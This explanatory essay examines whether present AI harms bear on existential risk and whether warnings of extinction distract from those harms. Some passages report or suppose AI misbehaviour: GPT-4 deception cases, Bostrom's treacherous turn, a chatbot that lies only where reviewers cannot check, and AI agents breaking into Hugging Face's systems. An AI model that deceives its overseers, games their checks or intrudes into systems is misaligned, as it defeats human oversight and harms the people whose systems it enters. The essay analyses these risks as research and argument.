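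Social media is one way Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think today's AI could add to existential risk. Recommendation algorithms promote whatever keeps people on a site, which is often something that makes them angry. Users become more polarised and easier to mislead, and they trust their governments less. If a dangerous virus then spreads, fewer of them will wear masks or accept a vaccine. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to the conspiracy theories that circulated during Covid-19 and worry about a repeat in a deadlier pandemic. Polarised politicians would also find it harder to pass laws to reduce other existential risks.

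Another route starts with rivalry between states. Governments that see AI as the key to military and economic power may race to develop it, cutting corners on safety and neglecting other threats. The tension could also make governments more likely to launch a nuclear first strike or build biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively single out this rivalry for further research because it affects five of the six sources of existential risk in their diagram.

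Their other routes are more specific:

- AI surveillance could help a repressive regime stay in power for good, which would count as an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition even if nobody died.
- Technology companies could use their wealth and influence to obstruct regulation. During a dispute over an Australian law in 2021, Facebook restricted news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.
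- Someone could use AI to design a dangerous pathogen.
- Training AI models emits carbon. One language model accounted for about 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, the equivalent of 125 return flights between New York and Beijing.

The carbon example shows that such a list can include weak links. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their routes as a hypothesis and assign no probabilities to them. None of the routes begins with a biased hiring tool, so even if every route is real, some ordinary AI harms may have little to do with existential risk.

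The comparison with Programme B depends heavily on the missing probabilities, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a pandemic will wipe out humanity, and that misinformation spread by AI accounts for one-twentieth of that chance. A campaign that removed a tenth of the misinformation's effect would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 20,000, fifty times as much as Programme B. If misinformation accounted for only a thousandth of the chance, the campaign would lower the risk by 1 in a million, the same as Programme B. Nobody knows whether the true fraction is closer to a twentieth or a thousandth.

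### Many small harms and one collapse

In those examples, AI makes some other catastrophe more likely. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI harms could also build up into a catastrophe of their own. She uses "decisive" existential risk for the familiar picture in which a superintelligent system abruptly destroys humanity or its prospects. In "accumulative" existential risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, where each emission is minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

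A long enough series of ordinary harms could wear down society's ability to recover from them, which challenges the distinction between ordinary harms and existential risk.

Her main scenario is set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Hackers break into household devices such as refrigerators and use networks of them to attack infrastructure. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. None of this has ended civilisation. Then:

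1. An AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents.
2. Financial markets, already unstable because of AI-driven manipulation, collapse.
3. Protests and riots break out. Years of disinformation have divided people so deeply that governments struggle to restore order.
4. The upheaval magnifies small errors in the AI systems that support hospitals and communications, and those begin to fail too.
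5. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse irreversibly.

If this is how a catastrophe would happen, a good deal of the work on today's problems would help prevent it. Better security might stop the attack on the power grids. If it didn't, a less divided public might get through the blackout without riots.

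The weak point in Kasirzadeh's argument is the claim that the collapse would be irreversible. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing Covid-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Interconnection explains why a collapse might spread across the world, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Her scenario gives much better support to a weaker version of her hypothesis, which she also mentions, in which the harms add up to a catastrophe that need not be existential.

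She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that the complexity is realistic, and proposes monitoring for early warning signs and running simulations. But she acknowledges that researchers still have to work out what those signs would be. She accepts that some ordinary harms are not dangerous in this way, and until researchers identify the signs, it will be hard to tell which ones are.

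A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's essay described a gradual handover of decisions to machines. This might end with machines in charge and everything still running, so it would more clearly be permanent. Preventing it might require limits on what companies may delegate, which better security would not provide.

Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks require central control of advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons, while accumulative risks require many separate bodies that monitor their own sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. She wants researchers to give the two kinds of risk equal attention, so someone who accepts her whole argument still has to divide a budget between them.

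### Shared problems, separate researchers

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety already work on some of the same problems, such as transparency. Ethics researchers want people to get a useful explanation when an automated system denies them something. Safety researchers try to trace how the parts of a model produce its behaviour, so they can monitor and control it. Inspecting a model could serve both purposes. It might have revealed that the hospital sepsis tool relied on doctors' antibiotic prescriptions, and it might one day reveal that a model is planning to deceive its developers.

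Ethics and safety researchers also both worry that tests may not measure what they are supposed to. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes ethics researchers who complain that many benchmarks don't clearly define what they measure. It also quotes safety researchers who examined tools for detecting whether a model represents a statement as true, and found that the tools might only be detecting whether the statement contained a negation.

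Even so, researchers in the two fields seldom discuss each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety researchers and laboratories. They used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, to give nearly every paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it engaged with the other field and one for how far it combined ideas from both.

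| Engagement with the other field | Combines ideas from both | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 95.4% of the total |
| Low | High | 72 |
| High | Low | 32 |
| High | High | 59 |

The researchers call the 59 papers in the last row "critical bridging" and the 95.4 per cent "disengagement". The word "disengagement" makes the division sound worse than it is, because it covers papers that mention the other field only in passing (34 per cent of all the safety papers and 21 per cent of the ethics papers). Many others had no reason to mention the other field; a paper on a better way to measure bias in loan decisions, for example, doesn't need to discuss extinction.

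The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers scored 272 papers, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures aren't an independent check.

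Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom, using 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences and keywords to classify authors by field. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. That share would be about half if the fields were similar in size and people chose co-authors without regard to field. But 51 per cent of these authors had work matching keywords from both fields. The published percentages are consistent if the count leaves those authors out or assigns each of them to one field, and either choice would make the fields look more separate than they are.

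Roytburg and Miller also say in their abstract that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields. Their detailed results are for authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors carry 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, and would exist without any divide between safety and ethics.

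Their better evidence is that a chain of five collaborations or fewer connects only 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are assigned at random. This suggests a real but moderate separation. It is weak evidence of whether the fields share methods, because researchers can use ideas from the other field's papers without collaborating with the people who wrote them.

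The bridging papers are a better guide to how much work already serves both concerns. About 30 per cent of the 59 deal with moral reasoning, such as whose values an AI system should follow. None deals with making systems robust against attack, which 20 per cent of the disengaged papers address. Roytburg and Miller suggest joint tests as a remedy, such as requiring a model to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while treating different groups fairly.

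Such tests would be useful because fixes can conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, and a proof that making a system both robust and protective of privacy is harder than achieving either alone. A developer who worked on only one of these problems could make another worse without noticing.

### When a fix stops working

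A fix for today's systems might also fail on more capable ones, for instance if they behave well only until they are strong enough to overpower people. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn". Häggström cites examples in which GPT-4 showed some skill at deception, one involving insider trading and another a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. He considers them isolated and relatively harmless, but worries that a larger model might learn to deceive people more systematically.

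Suppose a developer penalises a chatbot each time a reviewer catches it making a false statement. A simple chatbot may become more truthful. A more capable one could avoid the penalty by making false statements only where the reviewer can't check them. The reviewer would catch fewer errors in both cases, so the developer would think the fix had worked. If this happened on the first try where failure meant an existential catastrophe, nobody would get to correct the mistake.

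This argument shows that success on present systems isn't enough, but work on them can still be useful. A method that can't make today's chatbots truthful is unlikely to work on a superintelligence, so researchers can at least learn which methods to abandon. Some protections also don't depend on the AI being honest. For example, a backup generator can keep a hospital running through a blackout regardless of who or what caused it.

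The table gives rough judgements about four kinds of work.

| Work | Ordinary harm it reduces | How it might reduce existential risk | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking hiring tools for bias | Unfair rejections | Gives regulators practice at inspecting AI | The lessons apply only to simple products |
| Inspecting how models reach decisions | Errors like the sepsis tool's | Could expose hidden goals | A more capable model misleads the inspectors |
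| Training chatbots to be truthful | False information | Could make later systems more honest | The model deceives people where they can't check |
| Protecting power grids from hackers | Blackouts | Could prevent the attack in Kasirzadeh's scenario | A more capable attacker finds another way in |

### The climber and the chalk

A fix could also do harm because it works. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, but a fall from much higher would kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

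They apply the same reasoning to AI, using four premises:

- An AI safety failure is certain to happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure, because they delay the failure.
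- People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four are true, people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues don't apply this to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous over time, and locking a door doesn't help create more powerful burglars. They also don't object to developing an antiviral drug if an AI system is about to infect someone.

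Some invented numbers help to show what the argument depends on. Suppose that without a repair, an AI system soon causes an accident that kills 20,000 people. With the repair, it avoids that accident and becomes more powerful, and may later cause one that kills 2 million. Let q be the chance that the repair also prevents the large accident, and s the chance that the shock of the small accident leads people to prevent the large one. The expected deaths are

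with the repair: 2,000,000 × (1 − q)

without the repair: 20,000 + 2,000,000 × (1 − s)

The repair saves lives on average when q is greater than s − 0.01. In the climber's case, q is 0 because the chalk can't prevent her fall, and s is 1 because a low fall ends the climb. When s is 1, the repair is worthwhile only if q is greater than 0.99. But if developers would carry on after the small accident, s is 0 and the repair is worthwhile even if it does nothing to prevent the large one.

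Optimists think safety can improve faster than the danger grows, which would raise q. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures depend on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators, and that the last steps towards perfect safety are the hardest, while causing damage doesn't require such precision. Similarly, a dart player may find it more than ten times as hard to hit a bullseye that covers a tenth of the board as to hit the board at all.

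One reply uses the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town and then a city. If nobody can save the town or the city, it is still right to save the village, even though the first successful attack will then be on the town. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but doubt that AI is like this, because a final catastrophe isn't certain and a small disaster might make people more careful. Preventing a small disaster might also do harm if it made AI look safe, attracted more investment and so made AI dangerous sooner. They concede that this case needs careful weighing.

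The answer then depends on how people would respond to a disaster that killed thousands, and nobody has seen AI cause one. After smaller failures, people have usually fixed the immediate problem and carried on. The Flash Crash of 2010 led to circuit breakers, but automated trading continued. If that pattern held after a much larger disaster, s would be low and most repairs would be worth making.

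Readers raised two further objections in the comments on *AI safety a climb to Armageddon*, a LessWrong page about the paper. One pointed out that developers are rushing ahead even without a promising way to align AI, so withholding the chalk might not stop the climb. Another wrote that the main safety measure people like Yudkowsky want is a halt, which is more like asking the climber to come down.

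Philosophers also dispute whether failure is certain. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that another paper Cappelen co-wrote failed to substantiate the claim that extremely powerful AI systems will come into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend their doubts about alignment in reply. But even if Svarc is right, an accident or deliberate misuse could still kill 10,000 people, so the first premise of the climbing argument could still be true without such a conflict.

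Withholding a repair is also morally problematic, because the 20,000 victims of the small accident would die so that others could learn from it. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that some moral philosophers reject their fourth premise as a general rule, but think it would be desperate to rely mainly on that objection to avoid the argument's conclusion.

"AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" compares AI development to a climber who is bound to fall, and who will be hurt more the higher she gets. It allows that some safety measures could still be worthwhile. Handles fixed to the rock would help her climb higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall. A company fixing an AI system could likewise look for changes that would limit the damage if the system failed. Retraining a hospital tool that detects sepsis barely increases the power of AI, so the argument gives no reason to withhold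 the repair. A chatbot that stops inventing facts is a harder case, because its reliability may persuade companies to let it act without supervision. The company could address this by also limiting what the chatbot can do alone.

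## Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

According to the distraction argument, talk of existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms on a large scale. For example, a regulator whose visitors all want to discuss extinction may never hear about biased mortgage software. Even tools that serve both concerns are useful only if somebody asks for them and pays for them.

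Many critics argued in 2023 that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. Meredith Whittaker called the idea of an unstoppable machine a ghost story and said people were using it to "hijack attention" from the problem that regulation needs to solve. Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased software, warned that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Both are claims about cause and effect, so even people who disagree about how likely extinction is could in principle settle them with evidence.

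### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from what critics have said in the popular media. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It adds to the hype about AI and to investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate discussions of policy, where they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets AI companies steer public debate towards future risks.
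- It leads politicians to write bills about AI systems that don't exist yet.

The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the two.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the alarm about extinction. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, as they have long been in debates about other industries. Tobacco and energy companies, however, used their influence to play down the dangers of their products. Politicians are still addressing present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic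 risks from the largest models.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. That seems fair, but the argument could still be true. Newsom's veto shows what one governor chose, but not how many hours legislators and campaigners had already worked on the bill. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that there may be trade-offs. Someone worried about bias may want developers to clean up their training data, while someone worried about existential risk may think this achieves nothing.

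In this argument, "distracts" could mean several things. Talk of extinction might draw public concern, media coverage, the attention of lawmakers and regulators, or funding away from present harms. Any of these can change without the others. For example, newspapers might run extinction stories for a month while their readers still worry about jobs and foundations still fund the same groups.

Blake Richards, one of the critics behind the argument from checkpoints, has given the clearest account of how warnings of extinction might draw attention away from present harms, and it applies mainly to lawmakers. He says that politicians remember only a few items from any meeting, and that if one item is human extinction, they will certainly remember it in place of something like bias in mortgage decisions.

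### What companies might gain

Some critics think the distraction benefits the companies that build AI. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that by putting a hypothetical catastrophe at the centre of debate, the people building AI have cast themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that requires huge investment, minimal regulation and concentrated authority. It adds that nobody is discussing the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates.

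This argument is most convincing when it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. Suppose a legislature has time to pass only one of two AI laws. The first requires a licence for any system that could escape human control. The second makes companies pay for the copyrighted work they train on and compensate people whom their chatbots defame. A company with no system that needs a licence would pay nothing under the first law, but the second would cost it money immediately. Its executives may sincerely fear losing control of AI, and they would still profit if the first law passed instead of the second. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, similarly writes in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that if governments build regulations around a fantasy about the future, "we lose sight of where the real power lies".

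People who suspect the companies' motives disagree about what the companies want. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Donald Trump, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, the big companies want more regulation, and hope to scare politicians into passing rules that protect them from competitors. Noema's essay says they want less. A company might like rules strict enough to keep out rivals but too weak to trouble itself, though frightening legislators is a risky way to get rules that precise.

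In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) makes a third accusation, which he calls "doom marketing". A product that might end the world must be very powerful, and that power may attract investors and customers.

Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* replies that if the warnings are marketing, they are a massive failure. Politicians used the latest ones to call for hearings and pauses, just when the companies needed to grow quickly to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares to the public. The newsletter acknowledges that an individual whistleblower may get podcast appearances and a book deal from speaking out, but adds that this doesn't invalidate the warning.

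A company's motives don't show whether warnings of extinction displace action on present harms, since it could benefit from a distraction it did nothing to create. Laws about catastrophic risk may also burden companies, and Newsom vetoed California's bill partly because it could burden the state's AI firms. Supporters of the self-interest argument still need a case in which a law about hypothetical systems took the place of one about existing systems. They have mostly offered reasons to expect this rather than examples.

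### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on how warnings of extinction affect public concern. The experiments involved 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

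Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would see different content in the same tone.

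Participants then rated statements about AI's existential risks, present harms and benefits. The relevant ratings were "capability", how likely AI was to cause the problem or be capable of causing it; "likelihood", the chance of its happening within ten years; and "impact", how significant it would be if it happened. Hoes and Gilardi added the likelihood and impact ratings in the second experiment because they realised that the capability rating might be mixing the two together.

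The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the change in those ratings. The last column gives the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

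| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
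| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is clearly more than chance would produce. The other is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It means that after reading about extinction, people thought present harms would matter somewhat less if they happened, as the distraction argument predicts.

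The fall did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had everyone rate every statement instead of one of each kind. Based on its published figures, the true effect probably lies between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a large fall is unlikely, at least among Americans. Half the participants in the second experiment were British, but the third had none, so it can't show whether the headlines affected British people differently.

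Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about present harms than about existential risk. Participants rated present harms as more likely, and AI as more capable of causing them. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and takes the danger of extinction seriously, objects that this shows only which problems people expect. Present harms naturally seem more likely because they are already happening. Participants rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally. A ten-point scale may be a poor way to measure how bad people think a catastrophe would be, since it would be odd to think extinction no worse than biased software.

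Reading five headlines once also can't show what months of coverage would do. The ratings didn't force participants to choose, either. They could give both kinds of risk a nine, whereas editors have limited space and ministers have limited time. The first two experiments did ask people to rank outcomes, but Hoes and Gilardi base their test of distraction on the ratings. Hoes words the result cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

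### The record from 2023

Before these experiments, the main evidence came from a review by Grunewald, which Swoboda and colleagues rely on. Grunewald works in AI governance and says he is closer to the people worried about extinction. In late 2023, after that spring's open letters and warnings, he looked for signs that present harms were getting less attention as a result. He found five kinds of evidence, but thought each was weak by itself.

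The first was policy. President Biden's executive order on AI, from October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. Buolamwini, who had warned that month about losing legislative attention, called it "quite comprehensive, which is great to see". At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, by contrast, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out. The organisers had said beforehand that other international and national processes were better places to deal with bias and misinformation, and he found this reasonable, since summits tend to concentrate on global problems.

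Grunewald then applied a simple statistical model to Google searches to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. Most of the effects he estimated were too small to distinguish from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they normally vary), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches about "AI ethics" by 0.1, while searches for Buolamwini's organisation rose by 0.3. He admitted that the model probably left out other influences. Searches for most of these topics, including copyright, still rose over the period.

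His third piece of evidence was the Twitter follower counts of prominent AI ethics advocates, which seemed to grow faster during and after the period when extinction was in the news. Whittaker, Narayanan and Emily Bender each had a sudden jump in followers.

The fourth strand was funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its grant in 2021. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which had published a reply to the pause letter, received $1.1 million over two years, about two-thirds more per year than before. In November ten American philanthropies announced that they would spend more than $200 million on present harms, without giving a deadline. These figures make a sudden loss of funding implausible. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so any effects of that spring's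 warnings might not have shown up until later.

Finally, people who worry about extinction sometimes argue that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from overfishing or habitat loss. Grunewald wasn't convinced, because he thought that very few environmentalists care only about present damage, and that those few do complain about climate change taking all the attention. Their complaints give some support to critics who say that extinction warnings distract from present harms.

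*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract from more immediate dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The paper argues that focusing on immediate harms may not be enough either, because neither approach takes proper account of poorer countries. Its example is Kenya, where misinformation campaigns were under way before today's language models existed. Attention to present harms may therefore still miss many of the people suffering from them.

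### When worries compete

Mowshowitz and two other writers who take extinction seriously, Scott Alexander and Steven Byrnes, think that concern about one danger of a technology usually adds to concern about its others. Byrnes, borrowing from Alexander, compares AI to the police. Hardly anybody objects that discussing police incompetence distracts from police corruption. If stories about incompetence attract readers, editors will probably want stories about corruption too, and will cut something unrelated, such as property news, to make room. Mowshowitz adds that people who learn of a new danger from something don't usually decide that its other dangers are smaller.

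Byrnes himself points out a weakness in the comparison. The people who complain about police incompetence are generally the same people who complain about corruption, but those who warn of extinction from AI and those who warn of its present harms are often opponents. If a government acts on warnings of extinction, it implies that Yudkowsky was right and that Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known critics of such warnings, was wrong. Officials may then listen more to Yudkowsky's side on other questions. Critics of these warnings could therefore lose influence even if nobody became less worried about bias.

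One of Byrnes's readers thought he hadn't fully understood the sceptic's view, and asked him to imagine a police reformer who wakes up to find the newspapers full of stories about demons possessing police officers. The extra attention to policing is no comfort to her, because she doesn't believe in demons, interviewers keep asking her about them, and she may look foolish by association when the panic passes. Someone who finds extinction by AI equally absurd would naturally call the attention to it a "distraction".

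The two concerns compete directly when they draw on the same fixed budget. Mowshowitz accepts this, and also mentions short-term fixes that would work on today's systems but not on more capable ones. Another of Byrnes's readers noted that most newspapers assign reporters to particular subjects, so a technology reporter who spends a week on extinction can't spend it on hiring software. Byrnes replied that this might be true briefly, but that editors can reassign reporters, as they did when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Both may be right, in which case a sudden wave of extinction stories would push out other AI stories for a few weeks but could lead to more of them later.

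Mowshowitz thinks the debate over present harms interferes with warnings of extinction more than the reverse. He complains that disputes over AI ethics have made "safety" a dirty word to the Trump administration and many people in Congress, so anyone worried about extinction has trouble getting officials to listen.

The two sides could work together. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* uses the warnings to ask why ruthless private companies have so much power over the future, a question that matters whether or not extinction is likely. But the AI safety movement has not always looked for allies. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the field's founders believed that a small group of very clever people could save the world, and they kept quiet because publicity might set off a race to build superintelligence.

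### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

A resignation in September 2026 tested this argument. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and announced it on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

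The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, publicly agreed and gave his own estimate of the danger. Some later accounts, including one in the magazine Liberal Currents, attributed Hubinger's figure to Coxon. Within days, the *Wall Street Journal*, Fox News and the *Guardian* had covered the story, and two more AI researchers had quit.

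Coxon had expected people to suspect a publicity stunt, and denied it in the post. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value, because he had worked there for four months and employees don't own their shares until they have been there for six. This makes corporate marketing an unlikely explanation for his behaviour, though the company may still have benefited.

Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that Coxon received orders of magnitude more attention than a better-documented danger, AI agents breaking into computer systems. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and later that month Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. Narayanan and Kapoor recall only a few headlines about these incidents. They find the difference easy to explain. Hacks are in the news every day, these ones did no known harm to ordinary people, and few people rank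 AI among the most important issues. Extinction is frightening in a way that a security breach isn't. People in AI safety were also frustrated that the break-ins had made so little impression, and were eager to talk to reporters once Coxon gave them an opening. And the public was shocked to learn that executives who thought their products might kill everyone were building them anyway.

"Orders of magnitude" is their impression, not a count of articles, but nobody seems to dispute that the difference was large. The difference is weaker evidence of distraction than it first appears. The break-ins had already failed to attract much coverage by the time Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have been the cause. His warning may even have brought the break-ins back into the news. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports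 that he called such attacks "warning shots" and told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction but could hack into systems and badly damage infrastructure. NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End* also reports that he cited the Hugging Face attack, and Mint mentions the incidents at both companies.

A security breach fits more naturally into a story about AI escaping control than a biased hiring tool does. Mint's report doesn't mention discrimination, fraud or lost jobs. Extinction stories may bring attention to other problems, but probably mostly to those that look like early versions of the same danger.

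Several magazines responded by repeating a complaint critics had made in 2023. The Nation argues that speculating about uncontrollable AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that follows orders. Its main example is Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to list people to kill in Gaza, according to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, published in Liberal Currents, Grossman (2026) writes that existential risk deserves some attention, but that apocalyptic fantasies are "a useful distraction" for anyone who opposes the proven ways of regulating disruptive technology. He blames the American military's reliance on AI targeting for the bombing of a school in Iran that killed more than 100 children. He also cites an insurer that allegedly used an error-prone model to deny claims, and chatbots that encouraged people to kill themselves. Jacobin's *AI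 Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), published on 24 September, concentrates on damage in war, health care and education.

These articles fit awkwardly with their own argument that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. The Nation opens with Coxon and uses the attention he attracted to talk about Gaza. It also accepts that the researchers' fears are more than fearmongering, and demands that governments nationalise AI companies and set up international controls like those for nuclear weapons. Few supporters of the 2023 pause letter asked for as much. But opinion magazines exist partly to argue with the news, so what they print is a poor guide to what television programmes leave out. Philip Ball complains in Prospect that, despite the extensive coverage of Coxon and Hubinger, there was dismayingly little questioning of where their claims came from. Breakthrough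 Journal similarly complains that arguments about doom and corporate conspiracies have overshadowed careful analysis of the risk.

Merchant, a technology journalist, does not think AI will exterminate anyone, but he thinks the idea of extinction may now help build a broader movement against big technology companies. He suspects that Coxon's warning spread in 2026, when similar ones had faded, partly because people had become angry about data centres, the companies' behaviour and the harm AI was already doing. The companies had also become far richer, so fewer people could dismiss their staff as eccentrics. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the resignation finally made the public notice AI safety, but they think the extinction warnings are mistaken and doubt that more alarming language leads to better policy.

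### Which displacement the evidence supports

Narayanan used to believe the distraction argument but has publicly said he was wrong. He distinguishes the effect of extinction warnings on individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, from their effect on the campaigns that influence policy. He gave up the argument about campaigns too, because from Biden's executive order onwards he had seen the AI ethics and AI safety camps benefit from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. He and Kapoor make a narrower complaint about September 2026, that the media reward the most frightening claim over better-supported ones.

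Of the four possible displacements, media coverage is the only one where the evidence supports the critics much. It shows that extinction gets more coverage than better-documented dangers, but not that it takes coverage away from them. Showing that would require counting stories about bias, fraud and unsafe chatbots before and after 8 September and allowing for other news. The experiments are evidence against a large effect on public concern, at least in the short run. The policy record is also mostly evidence against displacement, though the British summit is a partial exception. Grunewald's funding figures show only that a few important grants grew in 2023, which is too little to judge how funders have divided their budgets since.

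## What the public worries about and what it ranks first

Polls can measure both concern, which is how worried people say they are when asked about an issue, and salience, which is how high they rank it against other issues. Americans are very concerned about AI but rarely rank it first, so campaigners with different aims can each find a poll that supports their case.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September, three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. It found that 73 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. To find out which problems people put first, Gallup (2026) asks "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets them answer in their own words. In October 2026, the advancement of computers and technology got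 1 per cent of answers in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, compared with 26 per cent for the government, 17 for inflation and 9 for immigration. The technology category had been below half a per cent from May to July.

Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that usually about half a per cent of people rank AI as their top concern. They suspect that most of those people have something mundane in mind, such as a data centre going up nearby. They write that people who work in AI find this hard to believe because it seems obvious to them that everyone's life will soon revolve around the technology.

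The two results are compatible because people can have any number of worries but only one biggest problem. If every adult ranked AI as the country's fourth most important problem, all of them might say they were very concerned, but none would be counted in Gallup's figure.

Gallup asks about "this country today", so someone who expects a dangerous AI system in 2035 can sensibly answer "inflation". Of the four meanings of priority set out earlier, the question comes closest to measuring urgency, and the answers show very little about how bad people think extinction would be.

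### Believing it and ranking it

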